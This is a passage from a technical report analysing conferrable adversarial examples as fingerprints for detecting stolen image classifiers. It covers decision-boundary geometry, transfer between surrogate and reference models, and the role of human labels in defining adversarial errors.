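The narrow sense is more useful for comparing the two kinds, because no example can fully belong to both, and it also fits the owner's problem. The claim that transferable examples make bad fingerprints is true only in the narrow sense, because a fingerprint has to transfer to surrogates and is therefore transferable in the wide sense. A transfer rate is just as ambiguous until we know which models it covers. An owner wants a 90% rate among surrogates, but the same rate among reference models would lead to false accusations.

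Even in the narrow sense, an example that isn't transferable need not be conferrable, because it may fool only the source model, as in the first row of the table. The table leaves out intermediate cases. If every surrogate and half of the reference models classify an example as "dog", it is partly transferable and partly conferrable, with a score of 0.5.

### An argument that conferrable examples exist

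A definition does not guarantee that anything satisfies it. In the February 2020 version, Lukas and colleagues argued from two premises that conferrable examples exist:

1. The source model and its surrogates share some targeted adversarial examples.
2. The set they share is not the same as the set that all models share, reference models included.

If both premises are true, some adversarial examples work on the source model and its surrogates but not on every model. Lukas and colleagues concluded that these examples are conferrable.

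Let A(f) be the set of altered images, each paired with a target label, that the model f assigns that label. Let Family be the set of examples that belong to A(f) for the source model and every surrogate. Let All be the set of examples in Family that also belong to A(f) for every reference model, so All is a subset of Family. If the two sets differ, the source model and every surrogate give some example its target label, but at least one reference model doesn't.

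The premise that the family shares some examples is redundant, because it follows from the premise that Family and All differ. If Family were empty, All would be empty too, and the two sets would be the same.

The two sets differ if even one reference model gives a different label to one of the examples that the whole family shares. Such a disagreement should be easy to find, because targeted examples often fail on independently trained networks.

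It is harder to find an adversarial example that every surrogate shares. The definition of a surrogate is recursive, so a thief could keep fine-tuning a copy on true labels indefinitely, and each new model would still be a surrogate. Probably no single error would survive in every model derived this way. A shared example is much more plausible for a limited set of surrogates, such as those that remain accurate after moderate modification.

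### Why the argument falls short

Even if both premises hold, they imply only that each example in question fails to transfer to at least one reference model. Conferrability requires that the same example fail to transfer to nearly all reference models. Suppose, for example, that there are two reference models, R₁ and R₂, and that the source model and its surrogates share exactly two adversarial examples, a and b, both altered images of cats with the target label "dog".

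| Example | Source model and all surrogates | R₁ | R₂ | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | dog | dog | cat | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| b | dog | cat | dog | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |

Both premises hold. Adversarial examples a and b fool every model in the family, but no example also fools all the reference models, so the set that fools the family differs from the set that fools every model. However, a and b each fool one of the two reference models, so each scores only 0.5.

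The guarantee gets weaker as the number of reference models grows. With n reference models, the premises imply that some example fools every surrogate but fails to fool at least one reference model, so its score is at least 1/n. They don't guarantee a higher score, because every example that fools all the surrogates could also fool all but one of the reference models. The guaranteed score falls from 0.1 with ten reference models to 0.01 with a hundred.

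The stronger premise that some example in Family escapes every reference model could repair the argument. But that premise is the conclusion Lukas and colleagues wanted to reach, so it needs its own evidence.

It is also unlikely to be true without exceptions. Anyone can train another reference model with a different architecture or random starting point, or with a worse training recipe. If enough people do, one of these models will probably label the altered cat "dog" through an error of its own. A realistic claim is therefore that an example fools a small share of reference models, and only experiments can show how small.

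Fingerprinting can work even if no example is perfectly conferrable, because the owner tests a suspect on many inputs. If a and b together form the fingerprint, every surrogate agrees with the source model on both, while each reference model agrees on only one. A threshold of 75% agreement would separate the two groups without error, although each example scores only 0.5 on its own. In practice, surrogates also disagree with the source model on some inputs, which narrows the gap between the groups, so owners still want examples with the highest scores they can get.

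### Judging all models from a sample

No owner can test every model a competitor might train. According to Lukas, the only known way to estimate how well an example transfers is to train a representative set of models and test the example on them. The method therefore also depends on the hypothesis that examples conferrable for the owner's models are conferrable for models the owner has never seen.

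A small sample says little about how rare an error is. Suppose an example fools a share p of all the reference models that competitors might plausibly train, and the owner draws n of them at random. The chance that the example fools none of the n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the owner does observe no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 18 reference models in Lukas's thesis, the limit is about 15%, so an example that fools none of them could still fool about one in seven independently trained models. Yang and colleagues construct their fingerprints with six independently trained models, for which the limit is 39%, and test them on a separate set of 120, for which it is 2.5%.

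This calculation is too optimistic if the owner used the same reference models to find the example. The search tends to select examples to which those models don't give the target label, but other reference models may still give it. In the February 2020 experiments, reference models used in the search never gave the target label, while unseen ones gave it 30% to 68% of the time. The owner therefore needs to test the example on reference models that weren't used in the search.

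The test models also have to resemble what competitors would build. The six independent models that Yang and colleagues use for construction cover only two architectures. Testing on more models with the same two architectures would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show how a third architecture behaves.

A thief chooses how to copy the source model, and a careful one will use any method that removes the model's errors with little effort. The transfer rate among the surrogates an owner trains can then be much higher than the rate among the copies the owner has to catch. Yang and colleagues construct their fingerprints with six surrogates made by fine-tuning and distillation, so those six provide little evidence about copies made in other ways.

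*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model. Their result concerns attacks on unknown models, but the owner of a fingerprint has the same difficulty with a competitor's model, which makes it hard to predict transfer without training all these models.

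*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) derives an upper limit on how readily an independent language model gives a fingerprint's target answer. Some inputs optimised on the source model also push unrelated models towards that answer, so the formula includes an allowance for this effect, called slack. The limit holds for an independent model only if the effect on that model stays within the allowance. A larger allowance covers more models but weakens the guarantee, and the researchers have to test actual models to find out how much slack they need. Strengthening the fingerprint on the source model tightens the limit for a fixed allowance, but the text that strengthens it can also start to work on independent models, so their measured agreement sometimes rises.

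Conferrability is a matter of degree, so a judge must set a threshold for how much agreement on the fingerprint proves that one model was derived from another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to set it. The judge can train several independent models and use their highest agreement, which catches most copies but may also flag an independent model that happens to agree slightly more. Using the lowest agreement among several extracted copies makes such false accusations less likely, but someone who steals a model can modify the copy until it falls below the threshold. The third option is the average agreement across both groups, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider the most sensible for real use. All three thresholds depend on which models the judge trains, so two judges could reach different conclusions about the same suspect model.

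## Where the two kinds lie among the decision boundaries

The conferrability score counts how many models give an altered image the target label. Whether the image separates copies from competitors depends on where it lies relative to each model's decision boundary and to the boundary people draw between cats and dogs.

### The two-class diagram

The two-label diagram by Lukas and colleagues shows the decision boundaries of one representative surrogate and one reference model. In the diagram, transferable examples lie where the two boundaries coincide, and conferrable examples lie where they differ.

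Where two models' decision boundaries coincide, both models make the same mistake just beyond the shared boundary, so any adversarial example there is transferable. No adversarial example lies exactly on the boundary, because the two labels tie there.

The part about differing boundaries is less reliable. A point can lie beyond both boundaries however far apart they are, which makes it transferable. Only one of the two models misclassifies a point between the boundaries, and that model may be the reference model rather than the surrogate.

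Whether an altered image of a cat is conferrable or transferable depends on which side of each decision boundary it lies. Both kinds of example lie on the "dog" side of the source's and the surrogate's boundaries and on the "cat" side of the human one. They differ at the reference model's boundary, where a conferrable example is on the "cat" side and a transferable one, in the narrow sense, is on the "dog" side. The three models can label the image "cat" or "dog" in eight combinations, and in six of these it is neither conferrable nor transferable. For example, the source and the reference model may both label it "dog" while the surrogate labels it "cat".

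### One line from a clean image

Suppose we start at a photograph of a cat and move through the input space in a fixed direction, so that the distance travelled is the size of the alteration. Suppose also that the source model switches from "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 1.0, the surrogate at 1.2, the reference model at 2.0 and people at 10, and that none of them switches back farther along.

| Distance | Source | Surrogate | Reference | People | Kind of point |
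|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.0 | cat | cat | cat | cat | Fools no model |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | dog | cat | cat | cat | Fools the source model only |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | dog | dog | cat | cat | Conferrable |
| 2.0 to 10 | dog | dog | dog | cat | Transferable |
| Beyond 10 | dog | dog | dog | dog | Truly the other class |

Altering an image further in the same direction can turn a conferrable adversarial example into a transferable one, so conferrability is a property of the particular altered image rather than of the direction of the alteration.

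A point at distance d is conferrable if it lies beyond the source's boundary m and the surrogate's boundary s, but before the reference model's boundary r and the human boundary h:

max(m, s) < d < min(r, h)

Here the conferrable interval is 0.8 long and the transferable one is 8.0 long. An attacker who only wants to fool models has no reason to stop in the shorter interval. The attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, typically went well past both models' boundaries. An owner looking for a conferrable example has to stop earlier.

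With a perturbation budget of 1.1, the search can find only adversarial examples that fool the source model alone. With a budget of 1.5, it can also find conferrable examples, and with a budget of 3, transferable ones as well.

Now suppose the stolen surrogate switches to the wrong label at 2.0 and the honest competitor's reference model at 1.2. Between those distances, the reference model repeats the source model's error while the surrogate is still correct. Closer to the photograph, only the source model can be wrong, and farther away all three models are wrong, so no point in this direction is conferrable.

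The inter-boundary distance of Tramèr and colleagues is 0.8 in both the original example and the reversed one, because it is an absolute value and does not depend on which boundary comes first. Predicting conferrability requires the signed difference r − s, which is +0.8 in the original example and −0.8 in the reversed one.

### How the score changes with distance

With several models of each kind, the conferrability score changes in steps along the line. Suppose the source still switches at 1.0, three surrogates switch at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and three reference models switch at 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6.

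| Distance | Surrogates that answer "dog" | Reference models that answer "dog" | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1.8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 |
| 2.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

The score rises as the alteration crosses the surrogates' boundaries, stays at 1 from 1.4 to 1.7, and falls as it crosses the reference models' boundaries. The scores at 1.3 and 1.8 are equal, but the alteration is too small at 1.3, where the example misses a copy, and too large at 1.8, where it wrongly flags an honest competitor's model as a copy.

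Testing more models can shorten the interval with a perfect score but never lengthen it, because a new surrogate may switch later than 1.4 or a new reference model may switch earlier than 1.7. If the two groups' switching points overlap, the score may not have a single peak. For example, if the last surrogate switched at 1.9 instead of 1.4, the score would be 0.67 at 1.5, 0.44 at 1.8 and 0.67 again at 1.95, and it would not reach 1 anywhere on the line.

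Experiments by Lukas and colleagues show the part of this pattern where conferrability falls as perturbations grow. When they raised the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.15, the conferrability score fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while the share of independently trained reference models giving the target label rose from 0.42 to 0.75. If the two transfer rates vary independently across examples, these figures imply that the share of surrogates (copies of the source model) giving that label rose only from about 0.84 to 0.96. A larger budget also lets the search choose a different direction, so the experiment doesn't follow a single line outwards from the original input.

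The February 2020 version reports low scores for two attacks. With a budget of 0.15, 11% of reference models assigned the target label to examples made by projected gradient descent, and these examples scored 0.10 on average. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard method, the figures were 86% and 0.12. The first score is low because the examples fooled few models of either kind, and the second apparently because they fooled most models of both kinds.

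### What the line leaves out

The line follows only one direction in the input space, and the order of the boundaries can change in another direction. An owner may find a long conferrable interval in one direction and none in a neighbouring one, so the search for conferrable examples has to cover directions as well as distances.

For each image, Paiton and colleagues took the directions in which a single network's boundary is closest, sampled 100 random directions from the space those directions span, and searched for the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary usually grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, though in some directions the boundary was much farther away. If the same pattern holds for related models, a conferrable example probably has conferrable neighbours in many directions, but Paiton and colleagues did not compare the positions of two models' boundaries.

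They also found that, at every boundary point they examined, the boundary bends towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. Two boundaries that curve differently can cross, which reverses their order. Networks trained from different random starting points had similar average distances and curvatures, but their boundaries could still lie in different places. For example, two networks can both have a boundary 0.2 away from a photograph, but on opposite sides of it.

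A line can also cross the same model's boundary more than once. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that most straight lines between pairs of images crossed a network's boundary once, but some crossed it several times. Multiple crossings were more common between test images than between training images. If the surrogate in the first example switches to "dog" at 1.2 and back to "cat" at 1.6, points between 1.6 and 2.0 are no longer conferrable, although they lie beyond the surrogate's first boundary. The minimum distance used by Tramèr and colleagues reflects only the first crossing.

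Most classifiers have more than two labels, so an image that leaves the "cat" region doesn't always enter the "dog" region. In the 50 closest directions around a test image, Paiton and colleagues usually found several different wrong labels. Adversarial training made the mix of wrong labels more even for every class except birds and ships. An owner therefore has to record both where each model switches labels and which label it switches to.

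### How much separately trained networks agree

Conferrable examples need reference models whose decision boundaries differ from the source model's. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how much the decision regions of separately trained networks differ in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random and took the plane through them, which contains the images and blends of them. They compared two networks' labels at 2,500 points on this plane and repeated the comparison for 500 sets of three images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points where the two networks' labels match.

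The table gives results for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer process an image as a set of patches, while ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks.

| Architecture | Test accuracy | Agreement between separate trainings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 83.74% |
| VGG | 93.13% | 80.92% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 75.13% |
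| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 66.51% |

Two networks that are each right on 95.30% of test photographs can disagree on at most 9.4% of them. The ResNet-18 networks disagreed on about 16% of the points in the planes, so their regions differ more in the space between photographs than their accuracy would suggest. One network may therefore make errors there that another doesn't. But many of the points are blends with no clear correct label, so two networks can disagree there without either being wrong.

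Decision regions also varied with architecture. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar regions, while the vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from them and from one another. A competitor who uses the same type of network as the owner is therefore likely to have more similar boundaries. The gap between surrogates and reference models may be smaller for such a competitor, so an owner who tests only dissimilar architectures could overestimate the gap.

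Somepalli and colleagues found less structure far from ordinary photographs. When they shuffled the pixels of the three images, the planes through them had large, uniform regions. A DenseNet, another convolutional network, labelled images of random pixels "bird", while the vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". The researchers also proved that a network whose output changes gradually enough is nearly constant over most of the input space. The boundaries that training shapes in detail lie near real images, and a search with a small perturbation budget stays near those images too.

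In *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, Lei, He and colleagues (2022) repeated each training ten times and measured how often the resulting networks gave the same image different labels. They used artificial images resembling those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Disagreement fell with longer training and more training data, and rose when some of the training labels were wrong. Repeats of a wide convolutional network disagreed less than repeats of narrower ones, which matches what Somepalli and colleagues found.

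These results suggest that conferrable examples are rarer when models of the same task are well trained. If more data brings every competent model's boundaries closer together, the reference models' boundaries will also move closer to the source model's. But Lei and colleagues used images that resemble ordinary photographs, and networks that agree on those may still disagree on adversarial images.

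Some networks have boundaries that are hard to reproduce. Somepalli and colleagues trained narrow versions of ResNet-18 on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. At the width where the network could only just fit its training data, its regions broke into many small fragments, which differed each time it was trained. In much wider networks, the regions were smooth and reproducible again. The owner of a fragmented model might find many errors that competitors' models don't share, but a thief's model could easily lack them too.

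### Whether a copy's boundary is closer to the source's

Somepalli and colleagues also compared networks that correspond closely to source, surrogate and reference models. They distilled a trained network, the teacher, into a student, and trained a control network normally with the student's architecture and initial weights. In almost every combination of architectures, the student agreed with the teacher more than the control did.

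A simple identity connects this result to conferrability. Let M be the teacher, S the student and R the control. Points where all three agree count equally towards both agreement rates and cancel when we subtract one from the other:

agreement(S, M) − agreement(R, M) = share of points where S = M ≠ R − share of points where R = M ≠ S

Suppose the student agrees with the teacher on 85% of the points and the control agrees with the teacher on 80%. Then on at least 5% of the points, the student agrees with the teacher and the control does not.

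Every conferrable example is a point of this kind, but not every such point is a conferrable example. The teacher and student may be right and the control wrong, or the point may lie beyond the perturbation budget. The comparison also used one control at a time, while a conferrable example must fail to transfer to nearly all reference models. The comparison is still good evidence that distillation transfers part of a network's boundary as well as its answers on ordinary photographs.

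Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, came closer to measuring the distances. They altered an image until a teacher network scored a chosen wrong label above the true one, repeated this with a student network using the same image and label, and compared the two alterations in length and direction. Ordinary distillation brought the lengths closer together than normal training did, but it barely changed how well the directions matched.

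Similar distances to the boundary are weak evidence that an adversarial example will transfer from teacher to student. If the teacher's boundary is 1.0 away in one direction and the student's is 1.0 away at right angles to it, a step across the teacher's boundary may not cross the student's. Poorly matched directions are also weak evidence that the boundaries are far apart, because each boundary is close to the image in many directions and two searches can end at different points even when the boundaries are nearly identical. Heo and colleagues would have had to measure the distance to the student's boundary along the teacher's direction to tell these cases apart.

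*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares models using alterations that each change a model's label on almost every image. The researchers generated many such alterations for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They identified the main directions of the source model's alterations and measured how closely other models' alterations followed them. The mismatch was about a third as large for extracted copies as for independently trained models. This indicates that a copy inherits some of the overall orientation of the source's boundary, though it doesn't show how far apart the boundaries lie near a particular image.

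Peng and colleagues found that, near individual images, an extracted copy's boundary can differ considerably from the source's. They took pairs of images from different classes and located the point between them where the source's two highest scores tied. At these points, the copies often had a large gap between their two highest scores, so they concluded that the points were far from the copies' boundaries. But a network's scores can change steeply, so a point with a large gap may still be close to a boundary. They didn't report these gaps for independently trained models, so the test doesn't show whether the copies' boundaries were closer to the source's than those of independent models.

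Nobody appears to have published inter-boundary distances separately for surrogates and reference models. Tramèr and colleagues compared only independently trained models. A direct test would attack the source model to get a direction from each photograph, then record where along it unseen surrogates and reference models switch to the target label and where they switch away from it. The test would then count the directions in which every surrogate switches to the target label before any reference model does, and still gives that label when the first reference model switches. The share of such directions would show how common conferrable intervals are.

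## What human ground truth does in the distinction

The conferrability score depends only on the labels that surrogates and reference models give. An image can score 1 whether people see a cat in it, a dog or nothing at all. Yet an adversarial example is a mistake, and a mistake requires a correct answer. In the method of Lukas and colleagues, the correct answer matters at three points:

1. The owner starts only from images that the source model labels correctly.
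2. The owner keeps the perturbation budget small and presumes that the true label stays the same.
3. The reference models learn from true labels.

No person labels the altered image. The reference models are the only check on it with any connection to true labels, so in effect they substitute for human judgement.

### How well models stand in for people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested models in this role on images designed to make them disagree. For each pair of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, they searched for images that the two models labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". A generator network produced the images, so they contained object-like shapes. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and ten of them judged each of the 1,008 images.

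The four models agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these choices. The design partly explains this result, because the two models compared in each choice always give opposite answers and a person has to side with one of them, so the average over the models must be about 50%. The more informative result is that no model did much better than the others. In a simulation, a model that judged as people do would have reached about 86%.

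Seventeen other robust models provide a fairer comparison because they played no part in the search. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. Models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

These images lie far outside any small perturbation budget, so the figures would probably be higher for slightly altered photographs. The results still show that training on true labels does not guarantee human-like answers away from the training data. The search for conferrable examples favours images to which its reference models don't give the target label, even if people would, so those models' labels are especially weak evidence of what an image shows.

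### Four images with a perfect score

The table shows four images made by altering photographs that the dataset labels "cat". For each image, every surrogate gives the source model's label and no reference model does. If we take that label as t, all four images have a conferrability score of 1. We use "transferable" here in its narrow sense, meaning that independently trained models also give the target label.

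| Image | Source and surrogates | Reference models | People | Adversarial for the source | Transferable | Conferrable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | frog | cat | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | cat | dog | cat | No | No | No |
| C | dog | cat | dog | No | No | No |
| D | dog | cat | 26 say cat, 25 say dog | Unclear | No | Unclear |

Image A is conferrable even though the reference models also misclassify it, because they give it a wrong label other than "dog". It would count as transferable in a study that accepts any wrong label. This cannot happen with only two labels, since a reference model that doesn't answer "dog" must answer "cat", which is correct. With ten labels, it could instead give any of eight other wrong labels.

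Waseda and colleagues found that even closely matched networks can make different mistakes on the same image, so image A is plausible. An owner might still prefer images that reference models label correctly, because if independent models already mislabel an image, the next one somebody trains could label it "dog".

With image B, the source model is right and the reference models are wrong. Someone might produce such an image by reversing the roles in Nakkiran's search, attacking several reference models while keeping the source model's prediction at the true label. The image would be an adversarial example that transfers among the reference models, but the source model would have no mistake to pass on. The extraction algorithm in the February 2020 version would still keep the image if the search produced it, because its last step filters candidates by conferrability score and records the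 source model's labels without checking that they are wrong.

Image B would separate the surrogates from the reference models in the table, but it is poor evidence against a new suspect. A competitor who independently trains a better model will also label it "cat" and appear to have copied. Independent training tends to produce the correct label, so a correct answer is not evidence of copying, but a particular wrong answer is, unless it is a common mistake. This is the main reason to require an error in the definition, even though the score does not need one.

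### When the alteration changes what people see

Image C was originally a cat, but people now see a dog in the altered version. The source model and its surrogates also label it a dog, while the reference models still label it a cat. The image is adversarial under a definition that compares the source model's answer with the original label. The comparison that matters here is with the correct label for the altered image, and under that definition the source model is right. As with image B, a competitor's more human-like model would look like a copy.

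Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the reference models' error in this case. They write the oracle as a function O that returns either a class or ⊥, a "garbage" label for inputs that show nothing recognisable. Given an input x that the model f classifies correctly, an altered input x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if:

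- f(x′) = f(x): the model keeps its label.
- O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥: people now see a different class.
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: the change is within the budget.

Image C is an invariance-based adversarial example for the reference models. In the more familiar kind, called sensitivity-based, the model changes its label while the true label stays the same.

As an image moves in a straight line away from a clean photograph, its conferrability score can stay high after its true label has changed. This happens when people switch labels before the reference models do. Suppose the source model switches from "cat" to "dog" at a distance of 1.0, the surrogate at 1.2, people at 2.0 and the reference model at 2.5. Images between 1.2 and 2.0 are conferrable. Between 2.0 and 2.5 the score is still 1, but people now see dogs in the images.

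The source model can also make an error by keeping its original label when the true class changes. If it and its surrogates still label an image "cat" when people and reference models see a dog, they share an error that unrelated models lack. Such an image fits the idea behind conferrable examples, but a search that requires the source model's label to change will never find it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested how easily the ground truth can change within a perturbation limit by altering handwritten MNIST digits towards the nearest digit of another class. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 21% of the alterations succeeded when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and 37% succeeded when the limit was 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits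 by hand within the larger limit, 88% succeeded. Another automated attack, which changed about 26 of the 784 pixels by any amount, succeeded on 55%.

They then tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter the label it assigns. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but some of the labels it guarantees are wrong for the altered digits.

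Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on these images. When a change within the 0.4 limit led people to label an image as a different digit, the ordinary network agreed with them 51% of the time, while five robust networks agreed 8% to 27% of the time. An owner whose reference models are very robust therefore runs a greater risk of keeping images like C.

For small colour photographs, smaller changes can be enough to change the label a person would give. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. From a small study with human labellers, they estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of the attacked images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues cite an experiment on the same dataset in which changes of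 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers.

Lukas and colleagues compare attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.15, which is about 38/255 if it applies to pixel values from 0 to 1. But they rescaled each colour channel to a standard deviation of 1 before training. If the budget applies to the rescaled values, it is only about 10/255, so the changes to the images could be conspicuous or fairly subtle.

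A smaller budget reduces the problem but cannot remove it. The smallest change that turns one class into another differs from image to image, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, and separately added random noise of the same ℓ2 length to the original. People would barely notice the noise. They also proved that no simple measure of size can solve this problem in general. Suppose a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. We could then label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, so finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

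### When people disagree

Image D has no clear true label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from 2,571 people, or about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each label, whereas datasets normally record a single label chosen by majority or by the dataset's creators. CIFAR-10 is well suited to measuring this disagreement because its images are blurry and some lie close to the boundary between two categories.

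If 26 people call image D a cat and 25 call it a dog, the source model's label of "dog" is wrong, but it would have been right if one person had switched from cat to dog. The source model and its surrogates still label the image "dog" while the reference models label it "cat", which may be useful evidence that the surrogates were derived from the source model. But it would be odd to call the image adversarial, and therefore conferrable, because of one vote.

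Agreement among reference models cannot replace human labels. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on single labels don't reproduce the spread of human answers, even where they match people on the most likely label. Ten reference models may all classify an image as a cat when people are evenly split on what it shows.

A simple way to bring ground truth into the score is to treat people as a third group of models. We would multiply the score by one minus the share of people who give the target label. Image A would keep its score of 1, images B and C would fall to 0, and image D would fall to 26/51, or about 0.51. The uncertainty depends on the number of people, just as it depends on the number of reference models. If none of 51 people choose the target label, the 95% upper limit on the share who would choose it is 5.7%, compared with 26% if none of ten people choose it.

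This correction would not exclude an image that people can no longer recognise at all, because nobody would call it a dog. But if people can't see a cat in it, the label "dog" is not a mistake about a cat. The owner should therefore also check that most people still see the original class, and should let them decline to answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button in its labelling task because a lucky guess could otherwise be mistaken for recognition.

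Errors in a dataset's labels can mislead the owner before the search begins. Suppose a photograph shows a dog but the dataset says "cat". A source model that answers "cat" appears correct, so an alteration that changes its answer to "dog" appears to be a successful attack when it has actually corrected the model. The result resembles image C.

Some disagreement may come from stable differences between people rather than carelessness. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images generated on networks' decision boundaries look different to different people. If so, each person has a slightly different boundary between cats and dogs, and the single human boundary in the diagrams is an average.

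### Whether small alterations sway people

The example in the previous section placed the human boundary at a distance of 10, far beyond every model's. Several experiments have tested whether people are that insensitive to adversarial changes.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the images by up to 32 brightness steps per pixel value to fool ten networks at once. As a control, they flipped the same alterations upside down before adding them, which makes the alterations almost harmless to networks. In the cat and dog group, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the control images, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32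 for broccoli and cabbage.

In another test, people had to choose between two incorrect answers. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, they chose the alteration's target class more often than chance, so the alterations did more than make the images harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues still regard these answers as human mistakes. They take the true label to be the one people give the clean image, and they kept the alterations small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give that label. This definition of ground truth also makes sense for fingerprints. If people mistake a cat for a dog only when hurried, the true label is still "cat", but if they still see a dog after looking carefully, the true label has probably changed.

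According to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), error rates under brief viewing were 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the altered images than for the controls, apparently in the same 38 people. A separate group with unlimited time made errors on 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls.

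They then tested smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, on nearly 400 people in each of three experiments. Participants viewed two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. Their choices followed the alterations about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one of these experiments, at 2 brightness steps, people followed the alteration on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%. People asked simply to classify the images made few errors even at 16 steps. In human judgement, the alterations had moved the images slightly towards another class but not across the boundary.

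People can guess the label a machine will give an image without perceiving the image that way themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers, and what remained seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Even if people could guess the machine's labels reliably, that would not show that the images' true labels had changed.

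The largest effects on people come from attacks on robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. The largest alterations in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per color value if spread evenly, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

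Alterations made with the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. When the alterations were made with one of the robust networks, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, though this doesn't show how people would answer if they looked for much longer.

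The distance to the human boundary therefore depends on the direction of the search, which the source model helps determine. With an ordinary network as the source model, the search is likely to find directions in which the human boundary is far away, so the usual assumption that the label stays the same is reasonable for small budgets. The search may instead move the image towards something that people also recognise as a dog if the source model is adversarially trained.

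Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network of the same type, trained from a different random starting point, which is a reference model in this report's terms. People needed alterations about twice as large as the reference model did to be misled equally often. If the reference model in the earlier example switches at 2.0, the human boundary would be at about 4 instead of 10. The conferrable interval would still end at the reference model's boundary, but many of the images beyond it that looked transferable would be real changes of class. The ratio of two is only an average, however, and the MNIST experiments show that people can switch before a very robust model does. The owner of a robust source model would have to show the altered images to people to know which are still mistakes.

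## How conferrable examples are found and what the measurements show

An ordinary attack needs only the model it is meant to fool, but a search for conferrable examples also needs surrogates, which are copies of that model, and reference models, which are trained independently. The search looks for errors that the surrogates share with the original model and the reference models do not. Lukas and colleagues introduced one such search, C-BIM, in the February 2020 version of their paper and its successor, the Conferrable Ensemble Method (CEM), in the January 2021 version.

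### The Conferrable Ensemble Method

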